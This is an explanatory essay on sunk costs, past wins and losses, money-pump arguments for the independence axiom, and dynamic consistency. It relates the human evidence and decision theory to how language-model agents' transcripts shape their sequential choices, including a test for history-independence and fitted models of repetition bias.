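# Sunk costs, past wins and losses, and dynamic consistency in language-model agents

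## What sequential choice is, and what a language-model agent sees of its past

In sequential choice, an agent makes several decisions in a row and knows at each one how the earlier ones turned out. Psychologists and economists have long studied how that knowledge affects people. Gamblers raise their stakes to win back what they lost, and companies finish bad projects because they have already spent so much on them. Programs that run on large language models now make series of choices too, with access to a record of their earlier steps, and researchers have begun to test them in the same ways as people.

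An agent started with $100 and has lost $40. Someone offers it another bet, $20 double or nothing on a coin toss. Which facts about the past should affect its answer?

The money the agent has left should affect its next choice, and so should anything it learned while losing. Suppose it lost the $40 in four bets of $10, and before the first bet it thought the coin was equally likely to be fair or to win only one time in four. Four straight losses are about five times as likely with the bad coin as with the fair one, so the agent should lower its estimate of winning the next toss from 37.5% to about 29%. If it knew from the start that the coin was fair, its estimate should stay at 50%.

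The $40 loss is different, because the money is gone whether the agent bets or not. Suppose a second agent has the same tastes and knows just as much about the coin, but started with $60 and has lost nothing. Both agents face the same possible futures, so on the usual view they should choose alike. If the first agent bets because of its loss where the second would decline, its choice is history-dependent, meaning that it chooses differently between the same remaining options because of what happened before. Decision theorists call the rule against such choices "separability", and some defend it with money pumps, which are series of individually acceptable trades that leave an agent worse off for certain. Not everyone accepts that honouring a past outlay is always a mistake.

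### Lotteries, utility and plans

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If the coin is fair, the $20 bet turns the agent's $60 into a lottery that gives $80 or $40, each with probability 1/2. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $60. The bet is fair because the agent also has $60 if it declines.

Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over how much the agent values each outcome. Suppose the agent values x dollars at the square root of x. Then the bet has an expected utility of (√80 + √40)/2, or about 7.63, while keeping $60 has a utility of √60, or about 7.75, so the agent declines the bet. An agent that prefers a sure sum to a lottery with the same expected value is risk-averse, and this one would pay up to $1.72 to avoid the bet. With its original $100, it would have paid only up to $1.01 to avoid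 the same $20 toss. A loss can therefore reasonably make an agent more cautious simply by making it poorer, and experimenters who let the remaining money vary may mistake this for an effect of the loss itself.

That arithmetic uses only final sums, but people seem to think in gains and losses. Prospect theory, the account of human choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, therefore adds a reference point, the level from which outcomes count as gains or losses. Let a gain of x be worth √x and a loss of x be worth −2√x, so that losses weigh double and each further dollar matters less than the one before. An agent that counts from its present $60 sees a gain of $20 or a loss of $20, which averages to about −2.2, so it declines. An agent that still counts from $100 is already down $40, which is worth −12.6 to it. The bet would leave it down $20 or $60, which averages to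 −12.2, so it takes the bet. Both agents have $60 and face the same coin flip, so their choices differ only because of their reference points.

A problem with more than one bet can be drawn as a tree. The agent chooses the branch at a decision point, and a coin toss determines it at a chance point. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every decision point it might reach. One plan for two tosses is to bet $20, then bet $20 again after a win and stop after a loss. Starting from $60, this plan leads to $40 half the time, and to $60 or $100 a quarter of the time each. The opposite plan is to make the same first bet, but stop after a win and bet again after a loss. It leads to $80 half the time, and to $60 or $20 a quarter of the time each. Both plans average $60, but the first combines a small chance of a large gain with a larger chance of a small loss, while the second combines a small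 chance of a large loss with a larger chance of a small gain. An agent is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a decision point, it chooses what it earlier planned to choose there.

### What a language-model agent has to go on

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed, so losing $40, for example, does not change them.

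To make an agent, developers put the model inside a second program that calls it in a loop. The program sends the model some text. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, for instance to place a bet or run a piece of code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next step. The transcript is this text of earlier turns, actions and results, and the model reads it afresh at every call. (Providers often store part of the computation for text that has not changed. That saves time, but the stored part holds nothing that did not come from the text.)

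The agent in the example therefore has no record of the evening or its balance beyond the transcript and any notes someone has added. Four lines of the transcript may record four losses, and a fifth may give the balance as $60. If someone deletes the four lines, nothing in the model's input distinguishes this agent from the one that walked in with $60. An experimenter can also create a planted history by adding four losses that never happened. A fresh context is a new call that contains the current problem without the earlier transcript. Persistent memory is whatever carries over from one decision to the next, whether the full transcript, a summary or a file of notes. In a long task, the program often has to cut or condense the older turns, because each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once.

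This makes some experiments much easier with models than with people. A researcher can give a model the same decision point a thousand times and change only the lines about what happened earlier, which nobody can do with a human gambler.

The same transcript can lead an agent to different choices, because the surrounding software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The model gives each candidate token a score, the software divides the scores by the temperature, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of the result. Suppose "bet" scores 2, "stop" scores 1 and there are no other candidates. The agent then bets 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A single run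 in which an agent bets after a loss is therefore weak evidence that the loss influenced the choice. Showing such an influence requires comparing how often the agent bets with one history and with another.

### What people do after outlays, wins and losses

The studies of language models mostly borrow their designs from a few experiments on people. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) is the standard source on unrecoverable spending. It defines the sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. Arkes and Blumer had the ticket seller at a university theatre randomly charge season-ticket buyers the full $15 or a discounted $13 or $8. Over the first half of the season, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Each group had fewer than twenty people,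 and the groups no longer differed significantly in the second half of the season.

Their questionnaire results are far more lopsided. In the best-known question, the respondent runs an airline company that has spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish. Another group read that an employee had suggested spending $1 million to build such a plane from scratch against the same rival, and only 10 of 60 agreed. The two choices differ in more than past spending, because $1 million completes a $10 million plane in the first story and buys a $1 million plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer reran the second story with a price of $10 million and again got 10 of 60, but that version asks for ten times as much new money. A model that answers these stories as people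 do may therefore be reacting to the money already spent or to the difference in remaining options.

Escalation of commitment, which is closely related to the sunk-cost effect, means putting more into a failing course of action, especially one the chooser selected. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, as Arkes and Blumer summarise it, business students who felt responsible for an earlier decision put more money into the option they had chosen when it had done badly than when it had done well. It is less certain how much the feeling of responsibility adds. When Arkes and Blumer retold the plane story about a company called Acme instead of "you", the share willing to finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, but a similar change to a story about ski trips made no significant difference. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication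 of Staw's study, from 2021, and one mixed result, from 2022.

In 1990, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described two ways that past wins and losses affect how people gamble. In the house-money effect, people take more risk after a gain because they treat the winnings as separate from their own money. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) expresses this as a formula. Losses normally weigh λ times as much as gains, with λ above 1, but any part of a loss covered by earlier winnings counts at face value. With λ = 2, a gambler who is $30 ahead and loses $20 feels a loss of 20, while one with no winnings would feel 40. If the first gambler loses $50 instead, the first $30 counts once and the other $20 counts double, for a total of 70. In the break-even effect, people who have lost money take more risk, but only when the gamble could bring them back to where they started.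 On this account, the agent that is $40 down would be tempted by a $40 toss but not by a $20 one, because winning $20 would not get it back to $100.

Other studies found people more cautious after losses. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that the response depends on whether the person has settled the loss or it is still on paper. Participants could bet on a die in each of four rounds. One number in six won and paid seven times the stake, so a $1 bet had an expected profit of about 17 cents. After the third round, some participants settled up in cash, while the others only saw their running total. Among people who had lost every time, the average bet rose by $0.23 in the fourth round if the loss was still on paper and fell by $0.15 if they had paid it.

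Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany with 203 people. After three losses, bets fell by €0.12 among those who had settled and rose by €0.04 among the rest, a gap less than half the size of the original and not statistically significant. Among participants who were ahead, the gap was significant, at €0.22, and those with unsettled winnings almost never staked more than they had won, as the house-money account predicts. The effect of settling up disappeared with lotteries that offered even odds, or frequent small wins and rare large losses. Even in the laboratory, then, human loss chasing varies with the odds and payoffs of the bet, so a model that fails to chase losses in one game has not necessarily departed from what people do.

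Unlike these experiments, which compare choices with other choices, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) compares choices with plans. People were offered up to 26 rounds of a fair 50-cent gamble and could leave at any time. One group decided round by round. Another first set a gain and a loss at which they would stop, and the software enforced these limits. Of those in the planning group who went on to gamble, 84% set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, so they planned to quit early when losing and play on when winning. The round-by-round group did the opposite, and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it. A fair coin decided that round, so the difference is an effect of the result and cannot come from differences between the people who won and those who lost.

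The same reversal appears in the records of 187,521 customers of an online brokerage that required a stop-loss and a take-profit limit on every trade but let traders change them later. Traders most often set the stop-loss closer to the entry price than the take-profit limit. Once a position was losing, they most often moved the stop-loss further away, and they tended to close winning positions by hand before the price reached the take-profit limit.

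Some people seem to know this about themselves. In the experiment, the share who took the first gamble was 13 percentage points higher when people could bind themselves to a plan. Decision theorists call choosers sophisticated if they foresee such changes of preference and plan around them, naive if they ignore them, and resolute if they simply carry out the original plan. When Heimer and colleagues had people state limits that did not bind them, these participants were as willing to start gambling as those with binding limits, but most then broke their limits.

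## The money-pump argument for the independence axiom and what it assumes about the past

Gamblers who break their own loss limits are inconsistent, but the inconsistency does not necessarily make them worse off. Decision theorists use money pumps to show that certain preferences can lose an agent money, including preferences that violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The pump for independence violations works only if the agent's later choices ignore the risks it ran earlier, and most of the dispute is about whether a rational agent must ignore them.

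### The axiom and a common way of violating it

The independence axiom applies to any lotteries X, Y and Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. It requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer XpZ to YpZ, where XpZ is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The idea is that Z is the same in both lotteries, so it gives the agent no reason to change its preference between X and Y.

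Many people violate the independence axiom. They choose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose this way in 1979. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, since a quarter of 80% is 20%, so the axiom requires the same preference in both. Economists call this the common-ratio pattern because the two chances of winning are in the ratio five to four in both pairs.

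No utility function fits both choices. Let u be the agent's utility for money, with the utility of nothing set at zero. The first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the agent should prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the two choices, because it is already part of u and the arithmetic holds for every u. People seem to mind a drop from certainty to 80% more than a drop from 25% to 20%, although both reduce the chance of winning by a fifth.

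### The pump, step by step

Let E be the event that a card drawn from a full, shuffled pack is a spade, which has a probability of 25%. An agent with common-ratio preferences holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if E occurs.

Before the draw, a trader offers to replace this ticket, for a fee of $10, with one that gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if E occurs. The agent now compares a 25% chance of $3,000 with a 20% chance of $4,000. It prefers the chance of $4,000, so it pays the fee.

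If the card is not a spade, the new ticket is worthless and the agent has lost $10. If the card is a spade, the agent has an 80% chance of $4,000, and the trader offers to replace that with a sure $3,000 for another $10. The agent prefers the sure sum, so it pays again and finishes with $2,980, which is $20 less than if it had refused every trade. Refusing would also have saved it the $10 it loses without a spade, so trading leaves it worse off whichever card is drawn.

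The exact fees do not matter, because Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, so there is always a fee small enough for the agent to accept. He also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise the trader might profit just from knowing more than the agent, which would not show a flaw in the agent's preferences.

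### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An agent that knows what is coming can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Result with a spade | Result without a spade |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first trade | $3,000 | $0 |
| Pay once and keep the gamble | 80% chance of $4,000, less $10 | −$10 |
| Pay twice | $2,980 | −$10 |

A naive chooser picks the plan it likes best before the draw, which is to pay once and keep the gamble. When the spade appears, it reconsiders, now prefers the sure money, and pays a second time. It has then followed the only plan that is worse than refusing to trade, no matter which card is drawn. Gustafsson distinguishes naive choosers from myopic ones, who treat each offer as the only choice they will ever make, but both make the same two trades in this pump.

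A sophisticated chooser reasons by backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last decision point and takes that as given when it makes the earlier choice. Here it predicts that it would swap the gamble for the sure money after a spade, so it can't count on paying only once, and its real options are to refuse or to pay twice. It refuses and keeps its original ticket. This avoids the pump but leaves the agent with a 25% chance of $3,000 when it would rather have had the 20% chance of $4,000, even after the fee. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, describes sophistication as second-best for this reason.

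The resolute chooser pays $10 once, sees the spade and turns down the sure money. It gets what it most wanted at the outset, and the $10 was not wasted. But it has refused a sum that it would have accepted if it had faced the same choice with no history.

### Pumps that work against foresight

If money pumps worked only on naive choosers, the argument would be little more than advice to look ahead. Gustafsson therefore describes a different pump, in which the agent loses money because it looks ahead.

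This time the agent starts with the ticket it prefers, which gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the card is a spade. Before the draw, the trader offers to let the agent pay $10 to keep this ticket and hear no further offers. If the agent declines and the card is a spade, the trader will offer $3,000 for the ticket, with no fee. A sophisticated agent knows it would accept the $3,000, so declining now gives it a 25% chance of $3,000, while paying gives it a 20% chance of $4,000, minus the $10. It prefers to pay. But it could have kept the same ticket for free by declining both offers, so it is $10 worse off whatever the card is.

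A similar money pump exploits cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent owns A, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020), a trader makes the agent up to three offers in turn: to pay a small fee to keep A, to swap A for B, and to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. Foreseeing this, it treats the second offer as a choice between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee. The agent still prefers A, so it pays to keep what it already owns. If a one-cent difference never changes the agent's preferences, a longer series of this kind can cost it more than a million dollars.

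Critics of backward induction object that it requires agents to trust their own future rationality even at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their pump to meet this objection. At every decision point, the choice that backward induction recommends also ends the series. The argument therefore works without assuming that an agent that has already chosen irrationally will later choose rationally. The pump against common-ratio preferences has the same feature, since no more offers follow once the agent pays the $10.

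A more natural objection is that the agent spent the $10 well. It foresaw that it would later do something it now disapproves of, and it paid to prevent that, much as people pay to join a weight-loss club. Gustafsson accepts in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the first choice seems rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent cannot get the ticket for free.

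Etchart-Vincent also doubts that the pump would work in practice, because competing traders would drive the fees down towards zero and a real victim would notice and walk away. Gustafsson considers evidence that people do not let themselves be pumped indefinitely. He replies that the argument he defends is about preferences and does not depend on the pump being a workable fraud. In his view, someone who changes their preferences to stop the losses has accepted the argument's point.

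The pump also covers less than the full axiom. It works against agents that reverse their preference, but not against one that prefers $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 and is indifferent between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, points out that ruling out reversals is not enough to derive expected utility, even with the other standard axioms. Lowering the sure sum slightly can extend the pump to such an agent. If the agent still prefers $2,990 to the 80% chance of $4,000, but ranks a 25% chance of $2,990 below the 20% chance of $4,000, it has reversed its preference and the pump applies. This step requires stronger assumptions, including that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences are transitive.

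### Separability and Hammond's theorem

All these pumps assume that, once the spade has appeared, the agent chooses between $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 as it would if there had been no draw. This assumption follows from what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a decision point does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. Many economists call the same idea "consequentialism", a name also used for a family of moral theories.

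Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, define separability exactly for two-stage trees. At each final decision point, the agent must pick one lottery from a set. The agent satisfies separability if a single rule specifies which picks are acceptable from each set, and the agent follows that rule wherever the set appears. The rule depends only on the remaining lotteries, so earlier losses and results can affect the choice only by changing which lotteries remain.

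Gul and Lantto call an agent consistent if it has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and, in every tree, chooses the plans whose overall lotteries rank highest. They then restate Peter Hammond's 1988 result that a consistent agent maximises expected utility if it also satisfies separability and its ranking is continuous and favours better chances of higher prizes.

The card example shows how the proof works. Suppose the agent picks $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 when offered the choice directly. By separability, it must also pick $3,000 when the same choice comes up after a spade. By consistency, it does so only if planning to take the $3,000 gives the best overall lottery. This plan gives a 25% chance of $3,000, so the agent must prefer that to a 20% chance of $4,000. The same reasoning applies to any sums and probabilities, so the agent satisfies independence in general.

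Gul and Lantto also assume that drawing a spade and then having an 80% chance of a prize is equivalent to a single 20% chance of it, because they judge every plan by the final probabilities of its prizes. Etchart-Vincent lists this assumption separately as the reduction of compound lotteries. She writes that, given reduction, separability and the other standard axioms, dynamic consistency holds if and only if independence does. An agent with common-ratio preferences therefore has to give up reduction, separability or dynamic consistency.

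An agent that gives up reduction can avoid both pumps. Suppose it values the 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,800, and evaluates a two-stage ticket by replacing the second stage with that figure. Before the draw, it then treats the ticket as a 25% chance of $2,800, which is worse than a 25% chance of $3,000. So it doesn't want to make the first trade, even though it would prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 settled in a single draw to the 25% chance of $3,000. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction, but that probabilities in decision trees become awkward to handle without it.

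Naive and sophisticated choosers keep separability and give up dynamic consistency. Sophisticated choosers do stick to the plans they adopt, but Etchart-Vincent's test requires an agent's choices in the tree to match those it would make if it had to settle everything in advance. The sophisticated agent fails this test because it would have chosen the 20% chance of $4,000 in advance. The resolute chooser passes, but it has to let the past affect its choice.

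### Machina's reply: risk already borne

Machina (1989) rejected separability outright in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Independence requires an agent to evaluate each branch of a lottery without regard to the others. Separability imposes that requirement at later decision points too, so an agent that rejects it in single choices has no reason to accept it there. As Gul and Lantto quote him, a risk that the agent ran but that did not come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which is different from being irrelevant.

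Under his proposal, the agent chooses after the draw by putting each remaining option back into the original tree, leaving the other branches as they were, and comparing the resulting lotteries by its original preferences. After a spade is drawn, taking the $3,000 therefore counts as a 25% chance of $3,000, and keeping the gamble counts as a 20% chance of $4,000. The agent keeps the gamble, as it planned to, and needs no willpower because this is what it now prefers. The money pump against an agent with foresight also fails, because the agent knows it would turn down the $3,000 and so has no reason to pay $10 to avoid the offer.

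This makes the agent's choice history-dependent, since the same agent would take the $3,000 if it had never faced the 75% risk of getting nothing. But Machina's rule justifies only choices that carry out the original plan, so it does not apply to the gamblers in Heimer and colleagues' experiment who broke their own limits.

His best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another, pointing out that a moment ago his mother preferred tossing a coin to choosing a child. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Her refusal seems sensible, and it depends on a toss that is now over.

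Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. When the outcomes are described this way, the mother's preferences don't violate separability. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, draw a different conclusion from a similar example. They argue that people may reasonably value chances for their own sake, and may value half a chance of a good at more than half the value of the good itself. Such values, they say, can justify violating both reduction and separability. Neither side thinks the mother should toss again, so they disagree mainly about how to describe what she is doing. Fairness to another child plays no part in the common-ratio case, so a defence of that agent's choice has to rest on the risk alone.

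Gul and Lantto seek a middle position. They suggest that an agent should feel disappointed or elated on reaching a later decision point only because its opportunities have changed. Suppose its best option at the start is still available, and every other remaining option was also available at the start. Then it has no reason for disappointment or elation, and should still regard that option as best. For an agent that is consistent in their sense, this weaker condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Preferences that satisfy betweenness can still violate independence in many of the ways people's preferences do. The mother's preferences violate betweenness, since she prefers the coin toss to either of the outcomes it mixes, but Gul and Lantto treat her case as one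 about fairness and so less relevant to choice under risk.

### McClennen's resolute choice and the case against it

Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book. As Etchart-Vincent presents his view, an agent's earlier and later selves are like people who can cooperate. It makes sense for the agent to stick to a plan when both selves can expect to do better that way than if each looked after only its own interests. The theory does not rely on preferences adjusting automatically.

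Of the two pumps against common-ratio preferences, McClennen's argument is much stronger against the one that works on agents with foresight, which is the one Gustafsson needs most. In the pump that catches naive choosers, a sophisticated agent has $3,000 after a spade, while a resolute agent has an 80% chance of $4,000, less a $10 fee. The later self prefers the $3,000 at that point, so only the earlier self gains from resolve. In the pump that works on agents with foresight, the sophisticated agent has the 80% chance of $4,000, less the $10 fee, while the resolute agent has the same chance without the fee, so both selves gain from resolve.

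Gustafsson replies that this comparison between having the plan and never having had it comes too late. After the spade, the later self is choosing between the gamble and $3,000, and it prefers the $3,000. If its preferences already include everything it cares about, refusing the money means acting against its own considered judgement.

He then considers other ways of making sense of resolve. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it really does want to keep the gamble, the agent has escaped by giving up the preferences in question, which hardly vindicates them. The plan might instead leave the agent unable to do anything else, but people can usually break their plans. Binding oneself, as Odysseus did when his crew tied him to the mast, is an extra option that the original problem did not contain. A trader could also charge enough for binding or for a change of preferences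 to make either one unattractive, and the agent would then face the original problem again.

The most interesting proposal is that the agent cares about keeping to its plan, or about not being pumped, just as it cares about money. "$3,000 after breaking the plan" is then a different outcome from "$3,000", and the agent may reasonably like it less. Gustafsson answers that the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and that having adopted it is not itself a reason to continue. He adds that an agent that wishes not to be pumped, but has already given up its chance to keep something for free, cannot get that chance back. He calls the lost chance a sunk cost and concludes that caring about it for its own sake is irrational.

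Gustafsson acknowledges that this conclusion restricts what an agent may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do. He has a good reason for the restriction, since without one any behaviour would count as consistent if the outcomes were described finely enough. But the pump then cannot independently prove that sunk costs should not count. Someone who thinks past outlays can give reasons, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did, will reject separability before the first trade, so Gustafsson needs a separate argument about sunk costs to persuade them.

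Etchart-Vincent describes another defence of resolve, which she takes from the psychologist George Ainslie and others. A person who breaks a private rule sets a precedent and will find the next temptation harder to resist. This gives the later self a reason to keep to the plan. Because that reason concerns only the future, it is compatible with separability, but it does not help an agent that knows it will never face such a choice again.

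Whether people can be resolute is a separate question. The few experiments available to Etchart-Vincent in 2002 suggested that people mostly respected separability and systematically violated dynamic consistency. This can be consistent with the evidence that people honour past outlays and react to past losses, because a person might ignore a risk they have survived and still be swayed by money they have spent. Resolute choice and Machina's rule also require the agent to remember either its plan or the parts of the tree it has left behind.

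### A model in which disappointment changes risk aversion

Machina's rule lets the past affect an agent's choices but does not predict whether bad luck will make the agent bolder or more cautious. Dillenberger and Rozen (2015), in *History-dependent risk attitude*, propose a model that does. Their agent faces risks that resolve in stages and classifies each result as elating or disappointing, depending on whether it clears a threshold. Earlier elation or disappointment affects how much risk the agent will accept later.

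Suppose the agent can win a ticket that gives an even chance of $100 or nothing. In one version of the first stage, the alternative to the ticket was $1,000, so getting the ticket is a disappointment. In the other, the alternative was nothing, so getting it is a pleasant surprise. The agent might then value the ticket at $35 after the disappointment and at $45 after the surprise. If offered $40 for it, the agent sells in the first case and refuses in the second, even though its money, its ticket and the odds are the same in both.

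This model violates the separability premise, because what could have happened affects the choice between identical remaining options. It can also violate reduction, because an agent whose caution depends on earlier results may value a two-stage lottery differently from a single draw with the same final probabilities.

Dillenberger and Rozen prove that their model is equivalent to two patterns of behaviour. First, the agent is more risk-averse after disappointment than after elation. Second, there is a primacy effect, meaning that early results influence the agent's attitude to risk more than later ones do. An agent that was disappointed and then elated should therefore be more cautious than one that had the same experiences in the opposite order, even if both now have the same amount of money. The first pattern is consistent with the house-money effect but is the opposite of loss chasing,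 so the model does not fit a gambler who raises the stakes after a run of losses.

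## How earlier turns enter a language model's next choice

Resolute choice and Machina's rule both depend on memory, and a language-model agent's memory is its transcript. If the transcript leaves out the agent's plan and the risks it has run, the agent cannot follow either one.

### The transcript as the agent's state

In the theory of sequential decisions, a Markov state is a description of the present that contains everything relevant to future choices. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the current layout is a Markov state because the moves that led to it don't matter for future choices.

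As Yuan and Xie (2026) explain in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, the standard method of training language models treats the prompt and everything the model has written since as the state. Two series of moves that leave a puzzle in the same layout therefore count as different states. Yuan and Xie trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two kinds of input. It solved 2.5% of Sokoban puzzles when given the starting layout and a list of its moves, and 76.1% when given the current layout at every step.

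A model that is given only the current layout satisfies separability automatically. But someone has to decide what the description of the current state can leave out, which is easy for a box puzzle and much harder for an agent that has spent a day working on someone's accounts.

### From transcript to choice

Let h be the transcript and a an available action, such as "bet" or "stop". The probability that the agent chooses a is

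P(a | h) = exp(u(a, h)/T) / Σ exp(u(a′, h)/T)

Here u(a, h) is the score of action a given the transcript h, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every available action a′. This is the softmax rule used to sample single tokens, applied to whole actions. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

An action's score reflects whatever in the transcript makes the action more or less likely, which may include the order of the options or how many times a word has already appeared, so the score is not a utility. When researchers can see only the choices, they estimate the scores and temperature by fitting a formula to those choices. The fitted temperature measures how closely the choices follow the formula, and it can differ widely from the temperature set in the software.

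Many models write out some reasoning before they act. If r is a piece of reasoning, the choice probability becomes an average over everything the model might write:

P(a | h) = Σ P(r | h) × P(a | h, r)

Suppose the agent that has lost $40 writes in 60% of runs that it should win the money back. It bets in 90% of those runs and 20% of the others, which makes 62% of runs overall. The loss can affect this figure by changing what the agent writes, or by changing how often it bets after writing it.

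### A test for history-independence

An agent's choices are history-independent if, whenever two transcripts h and h′ leave it with the same options, resources and information, P(a | h) = P(a | h′) for every action a.

A researcher who can see the token probabilities can check this with one call per transcript if the model answers without reasoning. When the model reasons first, the researcher can't add up the probabilities of all the texts it might write, so they have to run the agent many times. They need nearly 400 runs with each transcript to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between betting rates of 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

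Exact equality is an unrealistic standard for any real model, because harmless rewording also shifts the scores. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) uses a looser standard, under which contexts that are roughly equivalent in logic should lead to almost the same continuations. A good experiment therefore also measures how much neutral rewording changes the choice, and checks whether the past has a larger effect than rewording does, in a consistent direction.

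*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses a simpler test, which compares how often a behaviour appears after a turn that contains it with how often it appears after a turn that doesn't. The two rates should match if nothing carries over between turns, but they generally did not in the open models tested. This test cannot identify the cause. An agent that keeps betting may be copying itself, or it may keep getting good odds. Researchers can separate these explanations by using planted histories.

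What counts as "the same information" is the difficult part. A transcript can contain four kinds of material.

| Content | Example from a betting agent's transcript | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Resources left | The balance is $60 | It limits the possible stakes and affects how much a loss would hurt |
| Evidence about the world | Four losses with a coin that may be biased | It changes the estimated odds |
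| Evidence about what the user wants | The user complained after the second bet | It changes what counts as a good result |
| Irrelevant past | The balance was once $100, and the coin is known to be fair | On the separability view, it should not matter |

An agent violates separability only when the irrelevant past changes its choice. The same line of the history can be relevant or irrelevant, depending on what else the agent knows. For example, the four losses are irrelevant once the agent knows the coin is fair. In a software project, the finished code is a resource because it reduces the remaining work, but the money spent on writing it is not.

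Evidence about the user is the easiest kind to overlook. People know whether they still want their own projects finished, but an agent working for someone else may have to infer this, and three approved payments are a fair sign that the user does. If an experimenter shows a model those payments without saying what the user now wants, continuing may reflect a sensible guess about the user. Machina would also object to the table, because he thinks risks already borne can be relevant. He could still use the test to find history-dependent choices, but he would not call all of them mistakes.

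### A bonus for repeating the last action

Some agents keep repeating their last choice even when it yields nothing. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 100 times, with all earlier visits and results listed in the prompt. Each planet yielded gold a quarter of the time. With the sampling temperature at zero, each model chose the same planet on at least 80% of visits in 90% to 97% of its runs. After finding nothing, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

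To explain this, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula in which each result adjusts the estimated value of the planet visited, and softmax then selects a planet based on the two estimates. The fit indicated slow learning and almost deterministic choice, even when they had set the sampling temperature to 2. But the formula has no term for a tendency to repeat choices regardless of their estimated value, so all persistence appears in the fit as an effect of those values. They list adding such a term as a next step.

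Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) include one in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The core of their model is

P(a | h) ∝ exp(β × q(a) + b × R(a))

The value q(a) measures how good the action's expected consequences are, given how much the agent cares about the environment, its own payoff, the other player's payoff and the gap between the two payoffs. The precision β is the inverse of the fitted temperature. R(a) is 1 if a was the agent's previous action and 0 otherwise, so b is a bonus for repeating the previous action, or a penalty if b is negative.

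Three more parameters cover other ways an agent can fall short of its own preferences. The first is a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rounds. The second is the probability that the agent looks only one round ahead, and the third is the probability that it picks an action at random.

Suppose two actions have equal value, and the bonus b and the temperature are both 1. Without the bonus, the agent repeats its last action 50% of the time. With it, the probability is e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and the average run of identical choices grows from 2 to 3.7. Among eleven equally good actions, the same bonus raises the chance of repetition from 9% to 21%.

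After placing a bet, an agent with this bias will bet again 73% of the time, whether it won or lost. Someone who looked only at rounds after losses could mistake this for loss chasing. If the agent were paying for a project in instalments, the same bias would look like a sunk-cost effect. An experimenter can distinguish the bias from loss chasing by comparing the agent's choices after losses and after wins on the same bet, and from a sunk-cost effect by changing the amount already spent while keeping the number of payments fixed.

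Previous actions can also matter for good reasons, and the model of Abels and colleagues allows for this. In some of their games, the other player copies the agent's contribution from the previous round, so the agent's last action determines what the other player does next. The model includes this effect in q(a), not in b.

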